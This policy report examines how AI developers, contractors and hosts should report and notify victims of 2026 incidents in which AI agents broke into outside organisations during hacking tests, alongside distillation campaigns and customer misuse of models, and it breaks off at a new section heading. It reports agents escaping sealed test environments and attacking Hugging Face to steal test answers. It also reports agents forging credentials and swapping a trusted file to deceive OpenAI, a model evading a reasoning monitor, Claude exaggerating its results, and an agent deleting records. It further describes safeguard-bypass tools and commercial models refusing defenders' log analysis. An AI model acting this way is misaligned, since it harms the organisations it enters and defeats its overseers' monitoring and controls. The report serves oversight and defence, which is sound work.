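In 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools without step-by-step human direction) entered other organisations' computers without permission, mostly while their developers were testing the agents' hacking ability. In these cases the attacker's logs belonged to a known company, which was sometimes the only party that could discover the break-in, whereas reporting laws usually assume that the attacker is unknown and cannot be questioned.

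### The attack on Hugging Face

During an OpenAI hacking test in July, AI agents escaped a sealed environment and attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face to find the test's answers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat.

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

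| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in, without knowing its source |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity on its own research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events and tells Hugging Face |
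| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, publish theirs |

Hugging Face's staff had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, and by 16 July they had closed the flaws the attacker had used to get in and reported the break-in to law enforcement. They could tell that an AI agent had carried out the attack, but they didn't know which model it used. They suggested it was either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight one.

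They couldn't name the source because the agents had worked through other people's accounts and services. The agents ran some of the attack from a workspace that a customer rented from the cloud company Modal. They stored stolen credentials in a stranger's account at another service and passed instructions to the machines they had taken over through a public dataset on Hugging Face. An investigator who followed the traffic would have reached those accounts before reaching OpenAI, which had the agents' records of their actions.

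On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had stored, and asked the company to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials, and that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible. Hugging Face also told OpenAI that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. It is unclear when Hugging Face staff had found the name or whether they had recognised it.

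For four days after its disclosure, Hugging Face did not know whether it faced a criminal who might sell the data or come back. The agents had downloaded four private code repositories and put some other private data, partly in encrypted pieces, in public places on Hugging Face's own site. OpenAI's records could help find those copies.

Developers' safeguards also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but they refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model on its own machines. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders wider access to its models.

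### Warnings before July

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run used six Hugging Face access tokens that their owners had accidentally exposed online. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it shouldn't have. The technical report leaves unclear whether the team knew about the tokens, in which case it could have warned Hugging Face. OpenAI found no evidence linking the May activity to the July attack, so a warning might not have prevented it.

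On 27 June a security alert led staff to the hacking test, and they decided not to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of a server that supplied software to the research systems. They took the server offline and told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw the next day. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

JFrog got its warning within a day because software companies have an established practice for reporting flaws to one another. But OpenAI had no reason to warn Hugging Face on 5 July, since the agents hadn't yet attacked it. CISA's proposed rule under CIRCIA might have required a report by 8 July, three days before the attack, if an administrator-level compromise by the company's own agents counts as a substantial incident. OpenAI could argue that it doesn't. Even with a report, CISA wouldn't have known whom to warn either.

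Earlier detection would have helped more than an earlier deadline. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the models' reasoning as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but that system wasn't running at the time. However, when Anthropic tested similar monitors on its own incidents, described below, one model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated and miss the attack.

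Outsiders have limited means of checking OpenAI's account of its response. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but leaves out the warnings in May and June and everything OpenAI did after the alert on 19 July. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI for the answers that matter most for reporting, namely when staff should have realised what was happening and how fast they told others.

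### Did state law require a report?

OpenAI formally reported the break-in to the European Commission. It is much less clear whether it also had to report to California, the only state whose frontier AI law was in force in July.

The break-in clearly doesn't fit three of the four categories of critical safety incident, because it injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage. The fourth category covers a model deceiving its developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law and AI examined that category's conditions and concluded that the incident was arguably not reportable. They wrote before OpenAI published its technical report, which contains much evidence they didn't have.

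Arnold and Llerena thought the agents' actions might meet the criterion of **deceptive techniques against the developer**, since the models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the agents might simply have used every means available, and public information did not show whether they had tried to hide it. The technical report strengthens the case for deception. On 26 June an agent submitted a forged credential to make OpenAI's server grant it administrator rights. From 9 July, agents replaced a trusted file with their own under the same name, so that OpenAI's systems might run it.

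Fooling a machine seems to count as deceiving a developer, though OpenAI could call it ordinary hacking, because the definition covers getting around a developer's controls as well as its monitoring, and most of those controls are software. OpenAI could more plausibly object that these tricks were separate from the attack on Hugging Face. It says the file substitution, for one, didn't contribute to the attack. The tricks might then count as incidents of their own, which would strengthen the case for reporting them but not for reporting the break-in.

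Arnold and Llerena considered that the incident arguably also met the criterion of occurring outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled environment, not to attack a real company. The events of May support their view. Agents had tried to get past the same controls during training on a spreadsheet task and had set up an improvised message board while looking for a missing protein file, and neither task was a hacking test. In July, OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it also tried to seal the environment, so it is unlikely to have designed the test to produce an escape.

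Arnold and Llerena found the condition of **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest to satisfy, given the limited losses and the absence of injuries. But the condition concerns the risk an incident demonstrates, which can be high even when the incident does little damage. The statutory definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks with no meaningful human supervision. In under 13 hours, these agents used previously unknown flaws to go from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. The same abilities, used against a hospital network or a payment system, could plausibly do damage on the required scale.

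However, the law doesn't say what baseline to measure the increase in risk from. OpenAI could also argue that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it never meant to release and has since shut down. The evidence published in August makes a duty to report more likely than Arnold and Llerena thought, but a court could still rule either way.

If California's law applied, OpenAI had until 4 August to report, counting from 20 July. OpenAI's public statement on 21 July already contained more detail than the law requires, so the duty to report matters more for developers that would prefer not to disclose an incident.

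Arnold and Llerena would tie reporting to the information most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, and would extend it to models that developers use only internally. They are right about internal models, since the most capable model in this case had never been on sale. But a company can't easily judge within a few days what would surprise an official. A simpler trigger would be that a developer's model has entered someone else's system without permission. It requires no finding about deception or catastrophe, and it would cover all the break-ins in this section. (A later section examines the bills drafted or revised since July.)

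### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October.

OpenAI discovered the access in August, 44 to 74 days after it happened, and told the government 10 to 40 days later, depending on the exact date of discovery. Better monitoring could lead to earlier discovery, but once a company knows, the government will hear sooner only if the company decides to notify it sooner or is required to.

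Even if OpenAI learned of the access on the last day of August, ten days is a long time to wait before telling a government about its own health portal. OpenAI had told Hugging Face on the same day that it linked its agents to the break-in there. It may have needed longer in the Medicare case to establish what the agents had done or to find the right office. It may also have told Hugging Face sooner because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so OpenAI could expect its own role to come out. OpenAI published its long technical report on Hugging Face 15 days before it told the Australian government about Medicare.

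The American and European rules in the earlier sections wouldn't clearly have set a deadline for telling the Australian government, which was the victim. They require reports to go to the authorities of the state, country or union that made the rule. The Australian government needed to know which records, if any, the agents had opened and whether OpenAI still held copies. If the records had included patients' details, the government couldn't have warned those patients until it heard from OpenAI or found the access itself.

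### One contractor's tests, several developers

OpenAI ran the Hugging Face test on its own machines. The break-ins by Anthropic's models began in test environments belonging to Irregular, a company that sets up hacking exercises for AI developers. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left the machines connected to the internet, and models that had been told they were in a simulation attacked real organisations.

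Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Its staff searched 141,006 test runs and by 24 July had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and the public learned of the incidents on 30 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes all three.

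The search had missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic said in September that staff had found the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for an independent review by METR. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the model repeatedly tried to abandon an impossible task before it broke into an outside system and read one person's private information. The model used the same route to the internet as a model in one of the incidents disclosed in July. If someone had noticed the January break-in at the time, Irregular could have closed that route months earlier.

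Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". Less serious cases may exist, and Anthropic hasn't said how it judged severity. The scale is still reassuring, because the wider search covered training environments and many tests unrelated to hacking.

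Other developers soon disclosed incidents of the same kind:

| Developer | Disclosed | Who ran the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | 30 July | Irregular |
| OpenAI, one incident | 4 August | Irregular |
| Meta, one incident | 5 August | Irregular |
| Anthropic, one incident from January | 9 September | The same partner as in Anthropic's other three |
| Google, from a test in May | September | Not established |

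ComplexDiscovery names Irregular as the operator in the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases disclosed by early August, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also links all three developers' incidents to the company. Both accounts predate Google's disclosure, so they can't show who ran Google's test. Irregular therefore ran the tests involved in at least six incidents at three developers, but not those involved in every break-in of 2026.

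No public information shows whether Irregular warned its other clients. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the problem had affected clients other than the three known ones. OpenAI and Meta disclosed their incidents within a week of Anthropic's disclosure. Irregular may have called them after 27 July, or they may have read Anthropic's post and checked their own logs.

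Irregular said in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had waited to publish until all relevant customers had commented. That is a reasonable courtesy for a public post, but it would be a poor reason to delay a private warning, which needn't reveal anything about another client. Irregular could have told every customer on 27 July that some test machines had internet access and advised them to check their logs from January onward.

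Irregular also said that the disclosures all concerned one underlying issue from a single test scenario, and so were "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic's July post contradicts this, since each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objected that a shared cause doesn't make several break-ins one incident. He is clearly right for reporting purposes, because a developer needs to fix the cause only once, but each organisation that an agent entered must change its own passwords and perhaps inform its customers.

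Irregular was the only company that could compare incidents across clients. In OpenAI's incident and one of Anthropic's, the model attacked a real website or company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. If both developers used the same exercise, their models may have attacked the same organisation, and neither developer could have worked that out alone.

Anthropic has since tightened its requirements for outside testers. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists sealed environments, checks before each test, clear limits in the model's instructions and live monitoring that alerts a person and ends the exercise. These steps should prevent many incidents, but the published list doesn't require testers to tell Anthropic about a break-in within a set time or to warn their other clients that have the same fault. Anthropic's contracts may require more. If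 they don't, the notice terms suggested for suppliers in the previous section would fit here too.

### What the source of a break-in owes its victim

The laws in the earlier sections require a company to report incidents affecting its own systems, products or customers, or to tell an authority about harm involving its model. None clearly requires a company whose agent broke into another organisation to tell that organisation. The victim might be able to sue for negligence, but only if it learns of the break-in.

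The case for a duty to notify is strong. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions. Without Anthropic's message, they would have gone on using passwords that a model had copied. If the developer doesn't tell the victim, the victim's customers and regulators may not find out either.

The victims' experience so far depended on the company responsible:

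| Break-in | Access | Source knew | Victim told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's first three | April or later | 24 July | Two on 27 July; the third between 30 July and 9 September |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | By 9 September |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September |

Anthropic's three-day wait included a weekend, but that wouldn't justify the delay if an intruder might exploit the same weakness. Its trouble reaching the third organisation is easier to excuse, because a small company may have no security contact and its staff might well mistake a message about an AI break-in for a scam. When a source can't reach a victim within a day or so, it should ask a national cybersecurity agency to try.

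The victims aren't always obvious. Anthropic's Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic described the model's break-in at the security company that owned one of these systems, and told PyPI's staff what to look for. It later said it had notified all affected parties, but didn't say whether these included the owners of the other 14 systems. They should be included, because the model's code ran on their machines.

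OpenAI (2026) said in a July update that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and that it was notifying the services' owners. The account holders also need to change their passwords, but the update does not make clear who will tell them.

An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, shows that wider notice is possible. In August the Institute reported that Mythos 5 had sent phishing emails to real developers and planted malicious code in a real software project during one of the Institute's tests. The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A spokesperson told The Record that the Institute had found no harm and had notified the people and platforms affected.

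Companies have some reason to hesitate, because an early notice may be wrong and may amount to admitting a computer crime. The Record asked Irregular and the three developers whether law enforcement had contacted them about possible offences, and none answered. Lawmakers could reduce the worry about admitting a crime by preventing regulators from using the notice itself as evidence, as CISA proposes for reports under CIRCIA, while leaving them free to investigate the break-in.

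OpenAI has also said that developers have no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that doesn't look like a traditional security incident, and that it is working on a framework. That is a fair point about the German-language wiki that its agents turned into a message board, where outside researchers found about 18,000 posts. It applies much less to a break-in, because a developer that finds its software has entered another organisation's computers knows whom to contact without a new framework.

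A workable duty would require the source to contact the victim within 24 hours of reasonably suspecting unauthorised access, without waiting to work out why the agent did it. Anthropic's experience supports leaving the explanation until later. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to problems with the models' behaviour. By September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and it regretted making such strong claims about what the models believed.

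The victim's first need is for facts it can act on:

- when the agent got in, and through which accounts or flaws
- which passwords, keys and files it took, and where any copies are now
- what it changed or deleted
- whom to call at the source, at any hour.

Changes and deletions are easy to overlook. Anthropic's July post said that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The September assessment added that the model had deleted records. Anthropic may have told the company privately in July, but a victim told only about copying could keep relying on a damaged database.

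The source should also give each victim the agent's transcript for its own break-in, with other organisations' details removed. Anthropic has published one lightly redacted transcript and held back the others to protect the organisations involved. That is a good reason not to publish them, but it doesn't justify withholding a transcript from the organisation that the model attacked.

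## Copying a model through paid access

A distillation campaign is the mass querying of a model to train a rival one. Unlike the agents' break-ins, it does not start at a particular time on a particular organisation's computers. Anthropic says Chinese companies have collected about 200 million answers from Claude in this way, and no rule in the earlier sections clearly requires anyone to report it.

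### How one model learns from another

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at repairing software. It sends thousands of faulty programs to a stronger "teacher" model and keeps the good answers. It then adjusts the weights of its own "student" model to make the student more likely to give the teacher's answer to each prompt. With enough examples, the student can repair programs it has never seen. The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. The company can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts, and train the student to get higher grades.

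Distillation is a standard technique that AI developers use to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Some also publish models that others may train on. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a report that the American company Thinking Machines used several models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, to produce early training data.

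The people running the disputed campaigns don't have permission and hide what they are doing. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale effort to reproduce a model's capabilities without authorisation. The accounts used for it typically depend on stolen credit cards, logins and access keys.

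Developers call this copying theft because, as with stolen weights, a rival gets some of the benefit of expensive research at a small fraction of the cost, even though the developer keeps its files. In a memo to Congress described by the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI argued that the student model may also lack the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic reports from its own research that a student can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if the copied answers hardly mention those subjects. Because the practice hurts Anthropic's business, this finding needs independent confirmation.

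### What developers and agencies have disclosed

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a prompt and its answer. The September report described further campaigns by seven companies, including these three.

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 |
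|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | None | No count |

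In February Anthropic said it had identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same actors. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The figures for Alibaba show how hard it is to measure a campaign in progress. In a letter to two senators on 10 June, Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext (2026). If that count was complete, at least 122 million more must have followed in the eight weeks to the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. That rate is possible, since Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million a day, but the June count may have missed much of the traffic.

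OpenAI made its accusations in the February memo to the House committee on China. Mahmood gives the memo's title as "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI" in written testimony to the committee. According to Just Security, OpenAI said in the memo that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' answers automatically and had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from. Google also accused Chinese companies of coordinated campaigns that month, according to Uren (2026) in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

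The government took up the accusation on 23 April, when the White House science office sent federal agencies a memo blaming mostly China-based actors, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI followed with a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It says these companies have copied capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Anthropic's list also includes Xiaomi and SenseTime but omits StepFun.

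### China's reply and the public evidence

China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. It promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry also objected that the security agencies were intervening in ordinary commerce on behalf of private companies. In April the Chinese embassy had called the White House's accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

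DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* (2026). In February, CyberScoop could not immediately reach the three companies that Anthropic had accused.

The ministry has a point about double standards if the complaint is only that one model learned from another. But calling the technique neutral doesn't answer the allegation that the companies used stolen cards and false identities.

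*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, objects that the advisory gave no evidence. The objection is partly fair, because Anthropic has published counts, descriptions and sample prompts, but not the account records or network addresses that outsiders would need to trace a campaign to a company. In the same report, Anthropic published such details for a network of fake dating apps.

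The advisory also contains apparent drafting mistakes that make the rest harder to take on trust. It says DeepSeek copied several models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, until late September 2025. It also says Moonshot distilled GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and use under a permissive licence.

Several companies describe the same methods, and both Anthropic and OpenAI accuse DeepSeek, so it is reasonable to accept that large copying campaigns took place. The exact counts and the Chinese government's role are less certain. The agencies may have drawn on the companies' data, in which case their advisory is not independent confirmation.

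### Why no company sees a whole campaign

Chinese users reach American models through "transfer stations", resellers that pass requests along while hiding where they came from. Anthropic says one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. The networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's own service and cloud platforms. Anthropic can't examine the traffic that goes through a cloud platform like Bedrock.

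Larch, a fictional company, wants 40,000 answers a day about repairing software, for a total of 1.2 million in 30 days. It can buy access to the same model from the developer, a cloud host and a reseller. Each seller investigates any group of linked accounts that sends more than 20,000 similar requests a day.

| Seller | Larch's accounts | Requests a day | Share of the alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
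| Developer | 300 | 15,000 | 75% |
| Cloud host | 280 | 14,000 | 70% |
| Reseller | 220 | 11,000 | 55% |
| All three together | 800 | 40,000 | 200% |

Each account sends 50 requests a day, about as many as a busy programmer might. The combined traffic is twice the alarm level, but no alarm goes off. The requests sent through the reseller reach the developer under the reseller's account, mixed with those of thousands of other customers.

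The three sellers could compare the network addresses and payment details behind any group that sends more than 10,000 requests a day, and investigate when the same ones turn up at two sellers. This would be better than halving the alarm level, which would catch Larch but also legitimate companies that test their own products automatically. Larch could also respond to a lower alarm level by adding more sellers.

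A campaign can also use models from several developers. Anthropic says Zhipu collected answers to hacking exercises from another American developer's model and used Claude mainly to grade them. The other developer could see the exercises and Anthropic could see the grading, but neither could see the whole operation from its own logs.

Distillation from sold conversation logs is harder still to detect. Uren explains that transfer stations serve students, professors, programmers and hobbyists at prices 70% to 90% below the official ones. They can charge so little partly because they sell logs of their customers' conversations to Chinese developers. Anthropic says SenseTime bought such logs. The requests came from real people, so nothing in them would suggest distillation. The copying happens later on the buyer's machines, and only the buyer and the seller need know about it.

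### When would a report be due?

If a law required a developer or host to report a distillation campaign within 72 hours, the period could start when the first false account opens, when an analyst connects several accounts, or when the company works out who is behind them. CISA's proposed "reasonably believes" test points to the second, but an analyst's suspicion may grow over weeks, with no single day on which it becomes a reasonable belief.

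It is also unclear when such an incident ends. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool of accounts. A single report filed on the day of Anthropic's June letter would have covered less than a fifth as many exchanges as Anthropic later counted for May to July.

There is also no obvious number of exchanges at which copying becomes serious. If the threshold were a million, nobody would have to report Larch, since over the month the developer would count 450,000 exchanges, the host 420,000 and the reseller 330,000. That threshold would also have excluded the DeepSeek campaign that Anthropic disclosed in February. A much lower one would include many ordinary customers. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of harm, because Anthropic found that a student model can improve significantly with fewer exchanges than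 the campaigns collected.

It is also doubtful that distillation counts as a cyber incident. A customer who lies about its identity but otherwise uses the service as other customers do hasn't clearly broken into anything, although the advisory says the companies gained "unauthorized access" and so violated the terms of use. Osmonbekov (2026) notes that export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale either.

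Under CISA's proposed rule, the best argument for requiring a report is that the copying caused a substantial loss of confidentiality. This argument is strongest when a campaign extracts reasoning that the developer hides from its customers, and much weaker when it extracts ordinary answers, which the developer sells to anyone who meets its terms. Using a stolen access key is closer to a normal break-in, but the victim is then the customer who owns the key. If that customer has to report anything, its report will describe the stolen key and perhaps a large bill, but not the copying campaign.

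Regular reports would work better than a report for each incident. Every three months, large developers and hosts could tell an agency how many suspected exchanges and accounts they had found, which sellers were involved, who they thought was responsible and how confident they were. Officials could then combine figures that look small separately and compare campaigns without deciding when each began. But a quarterly report would be too slow to stop a campaign, so companies would also have to warn one another while it was running.

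### Sharing warnings during a campaign

The technical details useful to another company are network addresses, payment details, repeated prompts and the timing of requests. They go out of date quickly because the people running a network of accounts replace those that are closed. A seller that learns of a suspicious payment card today may be able to close ten accounts, but by next month the card may no longer be linked to any active ones.

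Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. Industry partners had also helped it identify some of the companies involved. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have their own information-sharing agreement, which a later section covers. Outsiders cannot easily tell how quickly such warnings spread or how many accounts they have helped close.

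OpenAI sent Congress a memo and Anthropic sent a letter. Both named the companies they were accusing and asked politicians to respond. These documents may lead to sanctions, but they do little to help a cloud provider find a fraudulent account the same day.

The government said in April that it would share intelligence with American companies and develop best practices, according to New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026). Uren was unimpressed and doubts that the United States can dismantle a market with so many paying customers. He is probably right about the market as a whole, but sharing intelligence can still make a campaign slower and more expensive. In the Larch example, even a simple comparison between three sellers would expose the campaign.

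The September advisory urges this kind of comparison across model providers, cloud platforms and the services that sell many developers' models through one connection. Its warning signs, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), include accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and groups of accounts that behave alike. A legitimate company that runs AI agents overnight could show some of the same signs, so these patterns justify a closer look but not an automatic ban.

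Resellers are hard to include in the exchange. A reseller may hold the only record of who bought access, but a dishonest one would learn which of its accounts had been discovered. Developers and hosts could at least require resellers, as a condition of sale, to answer questions about specific accounts within a day.

Help Net Security reports that the agencies' recommended defences include moving suspected operators to less capable models without telling them. Secrecy makes sense against a real campaign, because a warning would help the operator adapt. But if the suspicion is wrong, a hospital or a software company could rely on worse answers without knowing why. A provider that uses this tactic should set a short time limit on unconfirmed downgrades and tell customers once it has cleared their accounts.

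The accused companies' own customers may be the least informed. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly sent almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as coming from Moonshot's model. One customer, an engineer building a system for a large Chinese state-owned enterprise, sent requests containing working credentials from several companies. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers that their requests went to Claude. The customers had no way to discover this themselves. Anthropic could see the exposed credentials but had no contract with the people who needed to change them.

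## Misuse by customers and deployers

When a customer uses a model to attack or deceive someone, the prompts may identify the victim before the victim notices anything. Whether the developer can read those prompts depends on how the customer accesses the model.

### Who holds the logs

| How the customer uses the model | Who holds the logs | Who could report misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Account with the developer | The developer | The developer |
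| Access through a cloud platform | Usually the host | The host or the customer |
| Either of these with zero data retention | Nobody, unless the customer keeps its own | The customer; the developer or host only for what its filters catch at the time |
| Weights on the deployer's own machines | The deployer, if it keeps any | The deployer |

Under zero data retention, the developer or host analyses prompts and answers as they arrive and then discards them. Its filters can block a dangerous request but can't connect it with a similar one from last week.

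A developer can see misuse best when customers hold accounts with it directly. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, a total that covers breaches of any of its terms. But a developer may hold logs that nobody has read. Where Anthropic keeps business customers' data under its 30-day rule, a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it. After 30 days Anthropic deletes whatever it hasn't flagged, unless the law requires it to keep the data. If a victim discovers an attack two months later, the attacker's prompts may no longer exist.

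Who holds the logs depends on the product as well as the seller. AWS holds them for Bedrock, but Anthropic holds them for a similar product, Claude Platform on AWS. A victim or police officer would have to know which product the attacker used to know which company to ask for records.

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that when a deployer runs the weights itself, misuse can happen without the developer knowing. The security company Mindgard got around the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot. It alerted Moonshot but had not heard back when CBS News reported the story. A reply might have led to a safer next version, but Moonshot can't repair copies already downloaded.

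Some users combine a hosted model with software they run themselves. Anthropic found that a China-based user building military targeting software ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write missile guidance software had already built a simulation toolkit that worked offline. Anthropic could see only part of each project, and the work may have continued after it banned the accounts and lost that visibility.

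### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its programming tool, Claude Code. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the tool to try to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a small number of the attempts succeeded.

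Each target could see only what reached its own systems, whereas Anthropic had records of attacks on all of them. The campaign was still hard to recognise because the attackers had divided it into tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic detected it only because it went on for so long.

Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It also told industry partners. It made the public announcement on 13 November, about seven weeks after the ten days ended. Anthropic didn't say how many of the 30 targets it had notified, when it did so, or which authorities it had contacted. It may have counted as affected only the organisations that the attackers broke into, but the other targets needed a warning too, since the same group might try again.

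A developer should warn each target as soon as it is identified, without waiting to confirm the break-in, and say which of the model's claims are unconfirmed. Anthropic says in its full report that Claude often exaggerated its results, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the logs alone were poor evidence that an attack had succeeded. A target can check its own systems more easily than an outsider can. Delay is also dangerous, because there was evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams, and banning the Claude accounts would not have locked those teams out.

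No American rule in the earlier sections clearly required Anthropic to warn the targets. Under the defence clause, a target that held covered defense information would have had to report the break-in itself, which it could do only after discovering it. The EU's code of practice probably requires a report from the developer, but that report goes to the AI Office, so a developer could comply fully without telling any victim.

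### Stolen keys to Microsoft's hosted models

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers through the Azure OpenAI Service. In late July 2024 it discovered that someone was using customers' access keys to generate illicit content. Its investigation found that the thieves had collected the keys from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Microsoft sued in December 2024, and the case became public in January 2025, The Record reports.

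Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (27 February 2025) alleges that the defendants trafficked in stolen keys and built software to get around the service's safeguards. They and their users allegedly made thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* says the amended complaint names the main developers of the tools.

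Microsoft, as the host, was best placed to notice the stolen keys being used. A key's owner might see an unexpected bill, but Microsoft monitors for harmful content and unusual patterns of use. Monitoring patterns of use matters because three of the seven end users in the complaint were using somebody else's account but don't appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's terms. A filter for harmful images would not have caught them.

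Customers with confidential data can apply to have this monitoring modified if misuse is unlikely. A hospital may have a good case, but the assessment concerns its own staff, and a thief who steals its key could also benefit from the lighter monitoring.

The owners of the keys needed to know so they could cancel the keys. The people in the images also had an interest in knowing. Other AI companies may have had customers to warn, because the complaint describes what appear to be stolen Google keys and tools that worked with several companies' services. None of the rules in the earlier sections would clearly have required Microsoft to tell any of them, or OpenAI, whose model produced the images.

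A lawsuit cannot replace these warnings, because the owner of a stolen key needs to be told the same day. It can help a company identify the people responsible and shut down their websites, but this one became public more than five months after Microsoft discovered the misuse.

### Research that could support biological weapons

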